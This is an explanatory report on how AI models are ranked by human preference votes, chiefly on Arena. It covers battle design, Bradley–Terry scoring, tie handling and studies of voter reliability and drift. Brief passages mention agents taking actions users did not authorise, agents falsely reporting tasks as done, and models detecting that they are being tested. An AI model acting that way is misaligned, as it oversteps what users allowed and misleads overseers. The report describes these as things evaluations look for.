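# Ranking AI models by human preference, and the weaknesses of such rankings

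## What does it mean to rank AI models by human preference?

Ranking AI models by human preference means showing people answers from different models, asking which they prefer, and using statistics to turn many such choices into an ordered list. The models are mostly large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text and write a reply to what a user types (the prompt). The best-known ranking of this kind comes from Arena, a public website that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley opened in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena. They later renamed it LMArena, and then Arena in January 2026. Leading developers cite their places on its lists. How much weight the lists deserve depends on what a person's choice between two answers shows about the models.

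In this report, a preference judgement is a person's statement that one answer is better than another, or their score for a single answer. A rater is anyone who gives such a judgement, and a voter is a rater who volunteers on a public site such as Arena.

### Tasks without an answer key

Most standard tests of AI models, called benchmarks, give a model a set of prompts and compare its replies with the correct answers (SiliconANGLE, 2026). MMLU, for example, consists of multiple-choice questions, and HumanEval asks for short computer programs and runs them against test cases. Marking takes little work, and two testers who mark the same replies get the same result.

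Suppose a tenant asks a model for a letter to the landlord about a broken boiler. A good letter might be firm or friendly, three sentences or a full page, so nobody can write down the correct one beforehand. A tester could check that the letter mentions the boiler and gives a date, but a letter can pass every such check and still be one the tenant would not send. The tenant can tell whether they would send it, and preference ranking relies on asking people in the tenant's position.

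*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the paper in which Arena's founders set out their method, sorts tests by where the questions come from (a fixed list or a live stream) and by what counts as success (a known right answer or human preference). It describes three problems with tests that use a fixed list and known right answers. These tests leave out open-ended use. For many complex tasks, a definitive right answer is hard to establish or does not exist. Published questions may also end up in the training data, because developers train models on most of the text they can find on the internet, and a model can then recall an answer without working it out. Researchers call this contamination, and LMSYS (2024), the research group that started Arena, gave it as the main reason for building another test.

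These complaints call for different remedies. Programming contests such as Codeforces supply new questions every week that have right answers, so fresh questions do not require voting. Raters can also judge replies to a fixed list of essay prompts. Because Arena combines live questions with human judgement, it is easy to confuse the benefits of the two. Fresh prompts protect against memorised answers but do not make voters' judgement sound.

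Votes also determine the ranking when a question has a correct answer. If a voter asks an arithmetic question and picks the wrong answer because it reads better, Arena counts the vote like any other. As The Next Web (2026) put it, Arena measures whether people prefer an answer, not whether it is factually correct.

### One battle, from prompt to reveal

Arena's evidence comes from battles, blind comparisons in which two models answer the same prompt and the user votes. The prompt can be about anything. The tenant types the request for a letter into a text box, and Arena selects two models and displays their replies, labelled only A and B. If the tenant can't decide, they can send the same two models a follow-up ("make it shorter") and continue the conversation until they prefer one. The interface that Chiang and colleagues described also had buttons for a tie and for "both are bad".

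The site reveals which models wrote the letters only after the tenant votes. It then draws new models for the next prompt, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026). The order matters because a voter who knew that one letter came from a famous company might vote for the company. Models sometimes name their maker in a reply, and Chiang and colleagues used keyword filters to discard such conversations. Some models are identified only by a code name even after the vote, because developers use Arena to test models before release.

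Users can also pick two named models to compare side by side, or chat with one model directly. Arena's *FAQ* states that only votes cast while the models are anonymous count towards the rankings. Since March 2026, the company has turned 10% of direct chats into battles between two randomly chosen models, and Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that the company began counting those votes in May.

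Arena fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes. In this model, each competitor has a strength, and its chance of beating another competitor depends on the difference between their strengths.

### Comparing, scoring, and letting a machine judge

Arena could instead have asked the tenant to mark each letter out of ten. Chiang and colleagues decided against marks because it is hard to get many people to grade by the same standard. Two people who like a letter equally might give it a seven and a nine, but both can say which of two letters they would rather send.

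A bare vote does not record whether the preferred answer was slightly better or far better, or whether both were poor. The resulting scores are also relative. Adding the same number to every model's score would leave every predicted result unchanged, so the zero point is set by convention. A score of 1,500 therefore does not show whether a model is good at anything, only how often people would choose its answers over those of other models on the list.

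Human raters are slow, so for many purposes researchers replace them with an LLM judge, a language model that compares or scores answers. Two widely used tests, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, use LLM judges. Chiang and colleagues examined battles from two pairs of models and found that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, agreed with Arena's voters 75.6% of the time for each pair, about as often as human experts did. Researchers still need human judgements to check how well an LLM judge matches human preference.

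### The same judgements train the models

Developers use preference judgements to build models as well as to test them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a rater would choose. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The group of raters can be small. Anthropic's HH dataset, one of the best-known collections of this kind, holds 338,704 conversations from 143 people, by Chiang and colleagues' count.

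A bias shared by raters and voters can therefore affect both training and evaluation. Suppose both groups prefer long answers. Training on the raters' judgements makes the model's answers longer, and voters then choose the new model over the old one. The win may reflect only this shared preference, even though it looks like independent evidence that training improved the model. The two sets of judgements are also not wholly separate. According to Arena's *How It Works*, the company shares some user feedback with developers to help them build better models.

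### From Thurstone to Arena

In 1927 the American psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone published his law of comparative judgement, a way to derive a scale from comparisons. He supposed that a person's impression of something varies around a typical value from one occasion to the next. People will often disagree about which of two things ranks higher if the two are close together on the scale, and will almost always agree if they are far apart. The share of people who choose one over the other therefore gives an estimate of the distance between them. Thurstone applied the method to matters with no physical measure, such as how serious people think different crimes are.

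Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their version in 1952, with a simpler formula for the chance of winning. The Elo rating used in chess is closely related, and Arena first published Elo scores. Chiang and colleagues explain that Arena switched to the Bradley–Terry model because it gives better statistical estimates.

Machine translation researchers faced the problem of having no single correct answer well before chatbots. A sentence has many acceptable translations, so a program that counts the words shared with a reference translation can mark down a good one for using different words. From the late 2000s, the organisers of the field's main annual competition asked raters to rank several systems' translations of the same sentence. They later switched to scores from 0 to 100, so the field had tried both comparing and scoring before Arena existed.

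Arena opened the process to anyone who wanted to ask a question and vote, without recruiting or paying them. By January 2024 it had collected about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users on more than 50 models, and 77% of the conversations were in English.

### Arena in late 2026

On 22 November 2026, the text ranking of Arena (2026) listed 427 models and 9,241,799 votes. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first with 1,527 points, seven ahead of the next model. That lead corresponds to winning about 51 battles in 100. Other rankings cover web development, image and video generation, image and video editing, questions about pictures and documents, and web search. Some are much smaller than the text ranking. Arena's *Search Arena* (2025) had 109,629 votes on 13 models in December 2025.

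The site now also publishes measures other than preference rankings. Agent Arena, which opened in June 2026, ranks models that carry out long tasks with software tools, using signals such as whether users download the resulting files or have to correct the model. Arena uses an LLM judge for part of this scoring. The Alignment Index, which followed in October, looks for failures in such agent sessions, including actions the user did not authorise and false reports that a task is done.

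Published vote totals differ so widely that they cannot all measure the same thing. On 29 June 2026 the company's chief executive, Angelopoulos, in *$100M in eight months*, gave a total of more than 82 million votes, along with 700 million conversations and 10 million monthly visitors. The same day Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reported that users had submitted more than 10 million side-by-side evaluations. Angelopoulos's total covers the whole platform, without a breakdown. Since the text ranking held only 9.2 million votes five months later, most of the 82 million must lie outside it, in the image and video rankings or perhaps in modes that do not count towards any ranking. *Multimodal Arena* (OpenEnvision Lab, 2026) weakly supports this, with over 28 million votes on image, video and vision models, though it pools Arena's votes with those of another site.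 Constantin's figure describes blind comparisons and is close to the size of the text ranking, but it may come from the figure of 10 million visitors. The number of votes in a particular ranking is more useful than any of these totals for judging how firm a model's rank is there.

Most battles also end without a vote, so the rankings reflect only the preferences of people who chose to vote. In April 2025, Arena reported more than 3 million votes from tens of millions of battles.

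### The case for the method

The best argument for Arena is that its test questions don't exist until users write them. In June 2025 Arena said that around 70% of each month's prompts were fresh and argued that no model could prepare for them. A model can't memorise answers to new prompts, but its developer can still learn what kinds of question Arena's users tend to ask. The company has since also argued that fixed benchmarks stop working once a model detects that it is being tested, as quoted by the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 in *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). Arena's users make ordinary requests, such as asking for a letter to a landlord, which don't look like a test.

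The prompts are also varied. When Chiang and colleagues grouped them by topic, they found 600 clusters, from poetry to medical queries, and the largest made up only 1% of the total. Many prompts were hard enough to separate strong models from weak ones. GPT-4 beat Llama-2-70b-chat, a model from Meta, 96.7% of the time on 30 prompts about programming games in Python, but only 53.3% of the time on film recommendations. The judge was another version of GPT-4 and might have favoured its own family, but general favouritism would not explain why the gap varied so much by topic.

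To check the quality of the votes, Chiang and colleagues had Berkeley graduate students rejudge 160 battles between GPT-4-Turbo and one of two weaker models, Llama-2-13B or GPT-3.5-Turbo. These experts did not know which model was which, and they spent three to five minutes on each battle, using a search engine to check facts. Voters agreed with the experts in 72% to 83% of cases, and the experts agreed with each other in 79% to 90%. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between these rates to voters who made mistakes or missed factual errors.

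These agreement rates make the voters look somewhat more reliable than they were, because the contests were lopsided. Voters chose GPT-4-Turbo over Llama-2-13B 81% of the time, and one expert did so 89% of the time. Two people who chose at those rates without reading the answers would agree in about 75% of battles, excluding ties. The voters and that expert actually agreed in 73%. Agreement was better relative to chance in the other comparisons. When GPT-4-Turbo faced GPT-3.5-Turbo, voters and the second expert agreed 83% of the time, compared with about 71% expected from blind choice.

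However, a ranking can still be correct when many voters are careless. Random mistakes bring the results of each pairing closer to an even split, but the better model still wins more often than it loses, and enough votes will show this. The experts and the voters did prefer the same model in each of the two pairings. But errors that consistently favor the worse model can put it ahead, and more votes then only make the wrong order look more certain.

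Chiang and colleagues identified some possible biases in their own study. They expected their voters to be mainly hobbyists and researchers keen to try the latest models, and warned that prompts typed into a chat window might not resemble professional or specialised use. They also acknowledged that their study measured how helpful answers were but not whether they were safe.

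## How are the judgements collected, and does the method change the answer?

Arena records judgements that two responses are equally bad, but Anthropic's HH dataset leaves them out. Suppose a tenant asks for a letter to the landlord about a broken boiler and gets two useless ones. One threatens a lawsuit over a boiler that failed yesterday, and the other never mentions the boiler. On Arena, the tenant can click "both are bad", and Arena records the verdict. A worker who judged the same letters for the HH dataset was supposed to click a button near the middle of a scale, and Anthropic discarded such judgements.

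### What the rater is asked

Arena's "tie" and "both are bad" buttons record different things. Voters who press "tie" are comparing the answers with each other, while those who press "both are bad" are judging the answers against their own standard. *CommunityBench* (2026), which tests how well models answer on behalf of particular online communities, has raters press "tie" both when the answers are equally good and when they are equally bad, so nobody can separate the two cases afterwards.

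*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected the HH dataset. Workers saw two replies and a row of buttons running from a strong preference for A to a strong preference for B. They were told to use the middle buttons if the replies were about equal, especially if both had serious problems. The team dropped every comparison marked with the weakest preference and gave all the others equal weight.

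Instructions vary even more than buttons, so a click on "A" means something different from one project to the next. Arena leaves "better" to the voter. Bai and colleagues told their workers to reward the more helpful and honest reply, to check facts, and to distrust any web address, since the model had no internet access. Workers often preferred replies with dead links anyway. In a second task, the team asked workers to provoke the model and then pick the more *harmful* reply. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) told raters to rely only on their own opinion and ignore what the company might value. The raters for *CommunityBench* had to set their own taste aside and judge by a written profile of the community.

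Whoever collects the judgements also decides whether raters write their own prompts or judge answers to preset ones. Raters who write their own prompts know what they needed. For example, a tenant who asked for a letter knows what it was for. But usually only one person then judges each pair of answers, so there is no way to tell whether an answer lost because it was worse or because the rater had unusual preferences. Preset prompts let many people judge the same answers.

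Even the page people type on affects what they ask. In *VisionArena*, Chou, Dunlap and colleagues (2024) compared Arena conversations about images and found more homework, coding and diagrams in direct chats, and more captions, jokes and creative writing in battles. They guess that people use direct chat to get daily tasks done for free. If text users behave similarly, Arena's 2026 decision to turn some direct chats into battles will have brought more everyday work into the rankings.

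The order of the answers can also affect the result, since a rater may favour whichever comes first. Assigning positions at random spreads this advantage evenly between the models over many votes. An LLM judge can also repeat the comparison with the order reversed, whereas a person can't judge the answers afresh after reading them once. Zhang and colleagues had their LLM judge compare each pair in both orders and counted a tie when the two verdicts conflicted.

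### Three datasets side by side

Community Alignment, the dataset that Zhang and colleagues collected for Meta in 2025, makes a useful contrast with HH and with Arena's votes.

| | Arena | HH | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | Volunteers | Paid workers, mostly in the US | 3,603 paid raters in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India |
| Prompts | The voter's own | The worker's own | Preset prompts, then the rater's own |
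| Answers shown | Two, from different models | Two, from the same model or different ones | Four, from one model |
| Question | Which is better? | Which is more helpful and honest? In the second task, which is more harmful? | Which do you personally prefer? |

Published counts of HH's raters may not cover the whole workforce. Chiang and colleagues give 143 people and Zhang and colleagues give 115, and both figures match a survey of workers' backgrounds, which 115 general workers and 28 selected ones answered. Chiang and colleagues also count 338,704 conversations, exactly twice the 169,352 comparisons that Zhang and colleagues count, presumably because each comparison contains two versions of a conversation. At an early stage, about 20 people supplied about 80% of the data. Bai and colleagues chose which workers to keep by the quality of their writing, on the theory that people who wrote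 well would also judge well.

Meta's contractor paid raters between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on country and education, and checked that they were paying attention by including tests in which only one of the four replies was relevant to the prompt. The project removed more than 350 raters who failed its quality checks. At least ten people judged the replies to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how much raters disagree about the same replies.

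Community Alignment is most unusual in the replies it asks people to choose between. Zhang and colleagues first asked 15,000 people in the same five countries to choose among replies written to express different values, such as religious tradition or secular reason. Preferences varied widely within every country. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, almost all leaned towards secular reason and individual autonomy. On average, only 15% of sets of four replies generated in the usual way contained one that expressed traditional values. Telling the model to write four replies with diverse values raised this to 60%, and the team used that method for most of the dataset's replies.

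The researchers also tested how much the choice of replies affects what a model can learn. They had an LLM judge simulate a rater who always picks the more traditional reply, then trained a small Llama model on its choices. With one training method and ordinary replies, the trained model was more traditional than the original in 49% of comparisons, so it had learned nothing. The figure rose to 81% with deliberately varied replies, but only to 56% when the replies came from 21 models instead of one.

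That last figure is a concern for Arena, which also relies on differences between models to produce varied answers. If no model on the list gives the kind of answer some voters prefer, their votes can't reveal that preference. Voters can get around this by asking for the kind of answer they want, since they write the prompts.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, found that raters in HH and on Arena leaned somewhat towards the more agreeable answer, while raters in Community Alignment hardly did. The researchers suggest that a measured preference depends on who the raters are, what they see and what they have to judge, as well as on the answers themselves. This is plausible, but the datasets differ in all these respects at once, so comparing them can't show how much the instructions alone contribute.

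### Voters against experts

In the best-known check on Arena's votes, published by Chiang and colleagues in 2024, voters agreed with Berkeley graduate students in 72% to 83% of cases, and the students agreed with each other in 79% to 90%. The students disagreed mostly on prompts where a reasonable person could defend either reply. A voter who differs from an expert on such a prompt has not made a mistake, so perfect agreement is not the right standard.

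Chou and colleagues ran a similar check on image battles, using three doctoral students as experts. In the 100 battles the students judged, voters agreed with them 72% of the time and the students agreed with each other 77% of the time, leaving out ties. Including ties lowered these figures to 56% and 59%, so an agreement rate means little unless its author says how ties were handled. Either way, voters agreed with the students almost as often as the students agreed with each other. But Chou and colleagues only asked their experts which answer they preferred, whereas the Berkeley students were told to check facts. The image study is therefore better evidence that voters and experts share tastes than that voters notice errors.

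HH looks worse on this measure, because Anthropic's researchers agreed with their workers on only about 63% of some 320 comparisons. But HH's replies often came from the same model or closely related ones, while the Berkeley check compared a strong model with much weaker ones. Even careful raters disagree more when the replies are close in quality. Bai and colleagues ran into this problem when they had workers review each other's conversations. Workers who raised difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores, so the team could not use agreement to identify good raters.

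### Harsher verdicts on unchanged models

These checks compare people at roughly the same time, but raters may also change over time. Bai and colleagues noticed that the gaps between their models' scores had narrowed since an earlier experiment. They attributed most of this to a change in how the models generated text, but also wondered whether workers who had grown used to better models now expected more.

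Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, tested this idea on a much larger scale. They took Arena's public log of battles from May 2023 to August 2024 and kept only those in which neither model could have changed. The models they kept were either open-weight or dated versions that the developer promises not to change, such as gpt-4-0314. They excluded names such as gemini-pro, because a company can switch to a new model under the same name. This left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs of models.

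In a simple model of voting, a voter clicks "both are bad" when both answers seem worse than the lowest quality they will accept, and otherwise prefers the answer that seems better. For a fixed pair of models, such clicks can become more common because voters raise that minimum, because they read more closely and find more faults, or because the answers actually get worse, for instance when people ask harder questions.

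Chen and colleagues then compared each pair of models only with itself at other dates, so the arrival of better or worse models on the site could not affect the result. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% over the period and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in both mid-2023 and 2024. The share rose for all fourteen, and from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

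The direction of this trend is more certain than its speed. The year 2024 accounts for 92% of the votes, and a typical vote concerned a pair that stayed on the site for only about two months, so the long trend comes from joining many short, overlapping periods. Among the few pairs that voters judged over at least six months, the rise was 1.10 points a month.

The models also improved a lot. A typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against a typical one from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. Yet across all battles, "both are bad" made up 19.4% of votes at the start and 20.6% at the end. Voters' standards seem to have risen about as fast as the models improved.

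During 2024, voters picked a winner less often, but when they did, they chose the stronger model about as often as before. The share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.91 points a month, or about 14 points over the 7.4 months of 2024 in the log. These extra votes replaced decisive votes (those that picked a winner), while the share of ties hardly changed. The stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend, and the 95% confidence interval allows for a change of at most 1.9 points in either direction over the same period.

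The stronger model's share was less steady in 2023. It fell by as much as 9.4 points in the early months, when there were few votes on a small set of models, and from December it stayed 4 to 6 points below its starting level. The figure also pools many pairs, and the shares for some pairs may have moved in opposite directions.

### Looking for another explanation

Harder questions appear to explain only part of the trend. The log contains no text, but it records each prompt's language and length, whether it involves code or mathematics, and seven difficulty labels that a language model assigned by the same written criteria throughout. Controlling for all of these lowered the trend from 1.71 to 1.57 points a month. On easy English prompts with a single question and answer, the trend was 1.30 points a month.

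Prompts may have changed in ways that were not logged. Chen and colleagues estimate that unrecorded features would have to be 36 times as important as the recorded ones to explain away the trend. That figure depends on an assumption about how much of the variation in votes prompts could explain. If prompts could explain more of it, the figure drops to 2.7, which leaves more room for this explanation but still requires the labels to have omitted most of what mattered.

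A fixed model can also behave differently if the company running it changes its hidden instructions or length limit. Such changes would often alter the length of its answers. Only 8 of the 40 models that Chen and colleagues checked passed a strict test for stable length. The trend was 1.16 points a month on pairs of those 8 models and 2.12 points a month on pairs of open-weight models.

Arena's programmers edited the battle page 56 times during the period, and eleven of the edits were large. If a redesign had caused the rise in "both are bad" votes, those votes should have jumped on the dates of the large edits. The jumps around those dates averaged 1.6 points in size, the same as around 36 arbitrary dates, and the votes kept rising between edits.

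A change in who was voting can't explain the whole trend, because the same voters also grew harsher. Chen and colleagues followed 24,508 voters who were active for at least a month and found that they became harsher by 1.90 points a month. When the same voter judged the same pair more than a month apart, the figure was 2.30, though from only 11,642 votes. Newcomers may have added to the trend, since their first recorded votes were harsher by 1.25 points for each month later that they joined. However, the log identifies voters by network address, so a "voter" may be a household or an office.

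There is strong evidence that the voters changed, but weaker evidence of why. Meeting a strong model in one battle did not make people harsher in the next, which suggests that their expectations shifted slowly. However, the average strength of Arena's models rose in almost a straight line over these months, so the effect of better AI can't be separated from that of anything else that grew steadily. A higher standard and closer reading would also look the same in the votes. The log ends in August 2024, before any of today's leading models existed.

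### Correcting the drift

Because the drift affected nearly all models alike, we can measure it using models that did not change. Suppose that between March and June the share of "both are bad" votes rises by 6 percentage points in battles involving one model, and by 5 points in battles between other models, none of which changed. The 5 points come from a change in the voters, and only the remaining point could be due to the model.

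Chen and colleagues tested this correction on the 18 unchanged models with the most votes over at least four months. Before the correction, 17 of them showed a clear rise, and anyone who tracked them separately would have concluded that those models had got worse. Subtracting the monthly changes on other models' pairs reduced the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Only four models still had a clear trend, three upwards and one downwards. The correction is imperfect because the reference models keep receiving new prompts. Showing voters the same saved answers year after year would give a stricter standard.

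When data was collected at different times, comparisons between two answers are more reliable than absolute verdicts. A voter making a comparison can see both answers, while an absolute verdict depends on the voter's own standard, which gradually changes. A developer who pools "acceptable" and "unacceptable" labels from 2023 and 2024 as training data is therefore mixing two standards.

However, the steadiness of comparisons can hide falling satisfaction. If Arena had offered only A and B as choices, its log would have contained the same win rate for the stronger models throughout 2024 and no sign that voters were rejecting more and more of what they saw. Some of that dissatisfaction may be justified, if people now need more from these systems, and a measure of satisfaction should reflect it. Chen and colleagues therefore propose asking voters in every battle which answer is better and whether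 each one is good enough.

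## How do votes become a ranking?

A vote compares two models, but Arena's text ranking puts 427 of them in order. Many pairs on the list have never been compared directly, because Arena retires old models as new ones arrive. Arena has to infer how those models compare from their results against others.

### Why Arena does not simply count wins

A model's share of battles won depends heavily on its opponents, so ranking models by that share alone can mislead. By Arena's scores from November 2026, the leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, would win about 80 battles in 100 against the GPT-4 of March 2023, but only about 51 in 100 against the runner-up.

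Suppose model X has met only today's leaders and won half its battles, while model Y has met only models from 2023 and won 70%. If the leaders win 80% of their battles against those 2023 models, then X is stronger than Y, because X is level with the leaders. Yet counting wins puts Y first. Models on Arena do face different opponents, because the company's policy is to pick new and leading models for battles more often than the rest (*Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena, 2026).

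### From votes to strengths

The Bradley–Terry model deals with this by estimating every model's strength at once. If model A has strength a and model B has strength b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

where e is about 2.718. Equal strengths give each model a 50% chance, and a lead of 1 gives the stronger model 73%. The odds of winning are e^(a − b), which means that odds multiply along a chain. If A is a 2 to 1 favourite over B, and B is a 3 to 1 favourite over C, then A is a 6 to 1 favourite over C. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the formula in 1929, more than twenty years before Bradley and Terry found it again.

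Nobody can observe a strength directly. But for any trial set of strengths, the formula gives a probability for each vote that people actually cast. Multiplying these probabilities together gives the likelihood of the whole record, and Arena uses the strengths that make it as large as possible. In practice a computer adds logarithms instead of multiplying:

log-likelihood = sum, over all votes, of log P(the winner beats the loser)

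A result that the trial strengths gave a 90% probability lowers this sum by only 0.1, while one they gave a 10% probability lowers it by 2.3. The search therefore moves away from strengths that make many of the actual votes unlikely. Statisticians call this procedure logistic regression. In the version that Chou and colleagues used for image battles, each vote becomes a row of numbers, with +1 for the model shown first, −1 for the other and 0 for every model not in the battle.

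If every vote has the same weight, the best-fitting strengths make each model's expected total wins against the opponents it met equal its actual total. This is how the method allows for weak opponents. Y can win 70% of the time against old models and still have a modest strength, because the formula already gives modest models many expected wins against weak ones.

Arena then multiplies the strengths by 400/ln 10, about 173.7, so that a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1, and adds a constant. In *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil call this step "purely cosmetic" and explain that it puts the scores in the range familiar from chess. They give the multiplier as 400, which is right for strengths measured in powers of ten.

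The constant differs between lists, so only gaps between scores on the same list are meaningful. A worked example in *Arena-Rank*, the post that released LMArena's ranking code, gives Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,124 points. The same model had about 1,445 on the public list in November 2026, mainly because the two calculations use different constants. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of the French voting site Compar:IA, sets the average model's score at 1,000.

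### Three models, worked through

In an example with three models, A beats B in 60 of 100 votes, and B beats C in 60 of 100. Odds of 60 to 40 are 1.5 to 1. The natural logarithm of 1.5 is 0.405, and multiplying that by 173.7 gives about 70, so A is rated 70 points above B, and B 70 points above C. Voters have not compared A and C, but multiplying the two odds gives 2.25 to 1, so A should beat C 69% of the time.

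Now suppose A and C do meet, and split their 100 votes evenly. No set of three strengths can reproduce all three results. A has 110 wins from its 200 battles, B has 100 and C has 90, and the best fit is the one that matches these totals. It puts the models about 23 points apart:

| Pair | Votes cast | Best fit |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60–40 | 53–47 |
| B against C | 60–40 | 53–47 |
| A against C | 50–50 | 57–43 |

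The scores still rank the models A, B, C, but they describe none of the three pairs well. If the formula were true, chance would produce a mismatch this large only about once in fifty times. With 10,000 votes per pair and the same percentages, the fitted gaps would still be 23 points, but chance could not plausibly explain the mismatch. This pattern can arise if C is good at what A does badly, or if groups of voters want different things.

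### What a gap in points means

To turn a gap back into a win rate, use 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400)).

| Gap in points | Expected win rate of the higher model |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50.3% |
| 15 | 52% |
| 25 | 54% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

Up to about 100 points, every seven points are worth roughly one percentage point.

Gaps at the top are usually small. According to 凤凰网's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly chart on a Chinese news site, Claude Fable 5 led the text ranking in the first week of September 2026 with 1,507 points, and a version of Claude Opus 4.6 followed with 1,505. With that lead, Fable 5 would be expected to win about 503 of 1,000 battles between them. By 22 November, Gemini 4 Carbon led Arena's list, with two other Gemini 4 models and Meta's Muse Wonder within 15 points of it. Claude Fable 5.2, in eighth place, was 25 points behind the leader and would be expected to beat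 it in about 46 battles out of 100.

Even models 99 places apart can differ only modestly. The model in hundredth place on a slightly earlier version of the November table was 87 points behind Gemini 4 Carbon, so it should win about 38 of every 100 battles between them.

### Ties

The Bradley–Terry formula does not allow for ties. Chiang and colleagues explained that when Arena's team adopted the method in December 2023, it decided to count each tie as half a win and half a loss. A copy of Arena's early ranking code on Hugging Face gives "both are bad" votes the same value of one half. A vote that two letters to a landlord were equally excellent therefore had the same effect on the scores as a vote that both were useless, although the site recorded the two kinds of vote separately. This also means that the win rates in the table above count half of the ties as wins.

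Counting a tie as half a win for each model pulls scores together, because each tie is treated as evidence that the two models are equal. Arena publishes a second version of its text table that leaves ties out, which removes about a quarter of the leaders' votes. In that version, the gap between Gemini 4 Carbon and the GPT-4 of March 2023 grows from 238 points to 348, and Gemini's expected win rate rises from 80% to 88%. The two win rates are consistent. If 22% of battles between these models ended in ties and Gemini won 88% of the rest, its wins plus half the ties would come to 80% of all their battles.

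The order hardly changes. The first eight models are the same in both tables, and the largest move near the top is one version of Claude Opus 4.6 rising from eleventh place to ninth. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) found similar stability after dropping ties. The order on a set of Arena votes did not change, and only two pairs swapped places in another dataset of 45 models.

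Some statisticians prefer to treat a tie as a separate outcome. In a model that Rao and Kupper published in 1967, a voter declares a tie when the difference they perceive falls below some threshold. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) report in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* that a single threshold for all pairs fit Arena's votes badly, with errors above 10% for ties. Letting the threshold vary from pair to pair cut the errors about a hundredfold. Extra parameters always help a model fit the data it was given, but an improvement this large suggests that some pairs really do produce more ties than their scores imply. Such a model is better for predicting ties, but counting a tie as half a win for each side seems good enough for ranking AI models.

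### Why Arena gave up Elo ratings

Arena began with the Elo system from chess, which uses the same curve to predict results but updates the ratings after every game:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and one half for a tie. The constant K sets how far one battle can move a rating, and in the early code it was 4. If two models start at 1,000, the winner of their first battle goes up to 1,002 and the loser drops to 998.

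The order of the votes matters because each update starts from the last. Suppose A wins the first 50 of 100 battles against B, and B wins the last 50. After the first half, A leads by about 150 points. B's first wins then count as upsets and move the ratings further than A's wins did, so B catches up after about 32 wins. The remaining 18 or so put B roughly 65 points ahead. A Bradley–Terry fit to the same 100 votes rates the two models equally. Real votes are more evenly mixed, so the distortion on Arena was smaller, but the ratings did fluctuate.

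This sensitivity to recent games is useful in chess because players improve and decline, and a rating should follow them. Updating ratings after each game also suits a federation whose games take place all over the world, since each update needs only the two players' current ratings. Neither reason applies to Arena, which holds the full record of votes and ranks models that mostly stay the same. According to Angelopoulos and colleagues, the vote-by-vote score never converges, whereas a fit to the whole record converges to the true strengths as votes accumulate, provided that fixed strengths exist.

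Arena's first remedy was to shuffle the votes 1,000 times, calculate Elo ratings for each order and combine the results. This gave stable scores, but the confidence intervals were too wide because they included variation from the Elo method itself. Switching to Bradley–Terry narrowed the intervals and left the rankings almost the same.

The new method assumes that a model does not change, so Arena's team had to start listing dated versions separately. They had previously pooled the votes for two versions of GPT-4. After the split, the March 2023 version scored 1,201 and the June version scored 1,152, a gap that corresponds to a 57% win rate for the March version. Chiang and colleagues were not sure that users preferred the older version, since the mix of users might have shifted over the summer, and the March version had left the site before newer rivals arrived. They brought it back, and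 it held up over 1,000 new votes.

### How sure is a score?

The figure after "±" on Arena's lists gives the confidence interval. Claude Fable 5's score of 1,507 ±5 in September means a range from 1,502 to 1,512. Arena's published code uses 95% intervals by default. If Arena collected the votes again many times, with the same kinds of voters and prompts, about 95% of the intervals would contain the score that unlimited votes of this kind would produce.

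Until July 2025, Arena computed these intervals by bootstrapping. It drew a new set of votes at random from the real ones, allowing repeats, fitted the strengths again, and did this many times to see how much the scores varied. According to the changelog, Arena now uses a formula that gives nearly the same intervals in a fraction of the time.

Halving an interval takes about four times as many votes. Claude Fable 5.1 entered the list in September at 1,504 ±11 with 2,906 votes. By November it had 20,511 votes, seven times as many, and its interval was ±5.

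To compare two models, we need the uncertainty of the gap between their scores. If the errors in the scores are independent, this is the square root of the sum of the squares of the two scores' uncertainties. The September leaders were 2 points apart, with intervals of ±5 and ±4, so the uncertainty of the gap was about ±6 and either model could have been better.

These intervals account only for the randomness in which votes came in. Chiang and colleagues checked in simulations that the intervals contain the true strengths as often as they should, but they generated the simulated votes from the Bradley–Terry formula itself. When the formula is wrong, their preferred intervals are still valid for the best-fitting strengths, but those strengths may poorly describe the results between pairs of models. In the three-model example, a million votes would give very narrow intervals around gaps of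 23 points.

### From scores to ranks

Arena now publishes a raw rank and a rank spread for each model. The raw rank is the model's position by score. The rank spread runs from the best to the worst rank that the intervals allow. Arena defines a model's best possible rank as one more than the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. It defines the worst possible rank as one more than the number of other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of its own.

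The slightly earlier November table, from before Gemini 4 Neon joined the list, shows how this works:

| Model | Score | Interval | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,526 | 1,516–1,536 | 1–3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1,522 | 1,517–1,527 | 1–3 |
| Muse Wonder | 1,511 | 1,505–1,517 | 1–8 |
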